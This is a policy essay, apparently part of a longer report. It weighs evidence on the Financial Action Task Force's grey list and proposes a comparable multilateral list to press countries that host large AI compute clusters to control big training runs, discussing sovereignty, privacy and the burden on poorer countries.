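Governments already use public lists to press countries to control money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, assesses countries against common standards. It puts those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and keeps a "black list" for the worst cases. The FATF cannot fine anyone. Most of the harm to listed countries comes from banks and investors treating them as riskier.

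Kida and Paetzold estimated that damage in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They compared capital inflows in 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in inflows of 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. They estimated these parts separately, so they do not add up to the total.

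At that rate, an economy the size of Malaysia's would lose about RM150 billion a year, more than the data-centre investment Malaysia approved in nine months of 2026. The estimate may be too high, because countries are often listed when they have other problems that deter investors, and statistical controls are unlikely to capture all of them. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in 2016, using records of international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and trade showed no sign of an effect.

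Grey-listing may have little effect on investment in rich host countries. The United Arab Emirates was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, but its inflow of foreign direct investment rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023. Its government still worked hard to get off the list, so it may have cared about the country's reputation.

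There is better evidence that lists change countries' laws than that they change enforcement. Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. The FATF's 2022 review reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. It also reported that 52% of the countries assessed had the necessary laws on hidden company ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively. These figures cover all the countries assessed, listed or not, so they don't measure the effect of listing. The FATF does require evidence of enforcement, and sends inspectors, before it removes a country from the grey list.

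### A similar list for compute hosts

A list of countries that fail to control large training runs could be effective against the few hosts that depend on outside money and chips. Malaysian lenders have already paused deals over a legal risk from abroad. The list would be much easier to maintain than the FATF's, because few countries have clusters large enough for such runs. Assessors could test whether a host requires reports of large rentals, inspects data centres and answers other countries' requests for evidence.

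A warning about a country's data centres would also be weaker than the FATF's warnings about banks. Nearly every business needs a bank, so the FATF's warnings affect a country's whole economy, while this one would affect one industry. It would put little pressure on a host that could pay for its own clusters, or on China, which makes its own chips.

The United States has in effect begun such a list by naming five countries with a higher risk of chip diversion and promising to consider how well each cooperates. American officials also offer a reward. On 1 December a State Department official said that Washington wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres (HeadTopics' *US Official Says Singapore Will Set Standard for Trusted AI Data Centres*). But a list run by Washington would change with American policy, and the United States, the world's largest host, would be unlikely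 to list itself.

A body that includes both supplier and host countries would be more credible. It could start with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies supply most of what an AI cluster needs, and give hosts such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates a vote. Its members would first need a common rule against which to assess compliance, comparable to the detailed FATF standards that governments have accepted for decades.

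### Sovereignty, privacy and poorer countries

Hosts object that such pressure makes them enforce laws they had no part in writing. Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. A pollster who advises on AI, quoted by The Straits Times, warned that pushing partners too hard would drive them towards Beijing. Shared assessments would answer part of the hosts' objection, since hosts would help set the standard and could inspect the United States in return. But they would still face a penalty for keeping a law their own voters preferred.

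Customers also have reason to worry about privacy. A record of who rents how many chips shows a company's plans, and a host government might pass it to a national champion. A duty to report only very large rentals would exempt almost all customers, and the reports would not need to include code or training data. The analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post called for a confidential reporting system that would identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Foreign developers may doubt that every host government would keep those secrets, especially one with its own state-backed AI company.

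Poorer countries have suffered under financial blacklisting because banks sometimes find it cheaper to drop customers there than to check them. The FATF responded in 2024 by focusing on countries with larger financial sectors and giving the least developed ones more time. A compute list could exempt any country without a large cluster, which would leave out most of the poorest. The burden would then fall on a country trying to attract its first large cluster, with few inspectors and already nervous lenders. Supplier states could pay for training and inspections there, which would cost far less than the chips.
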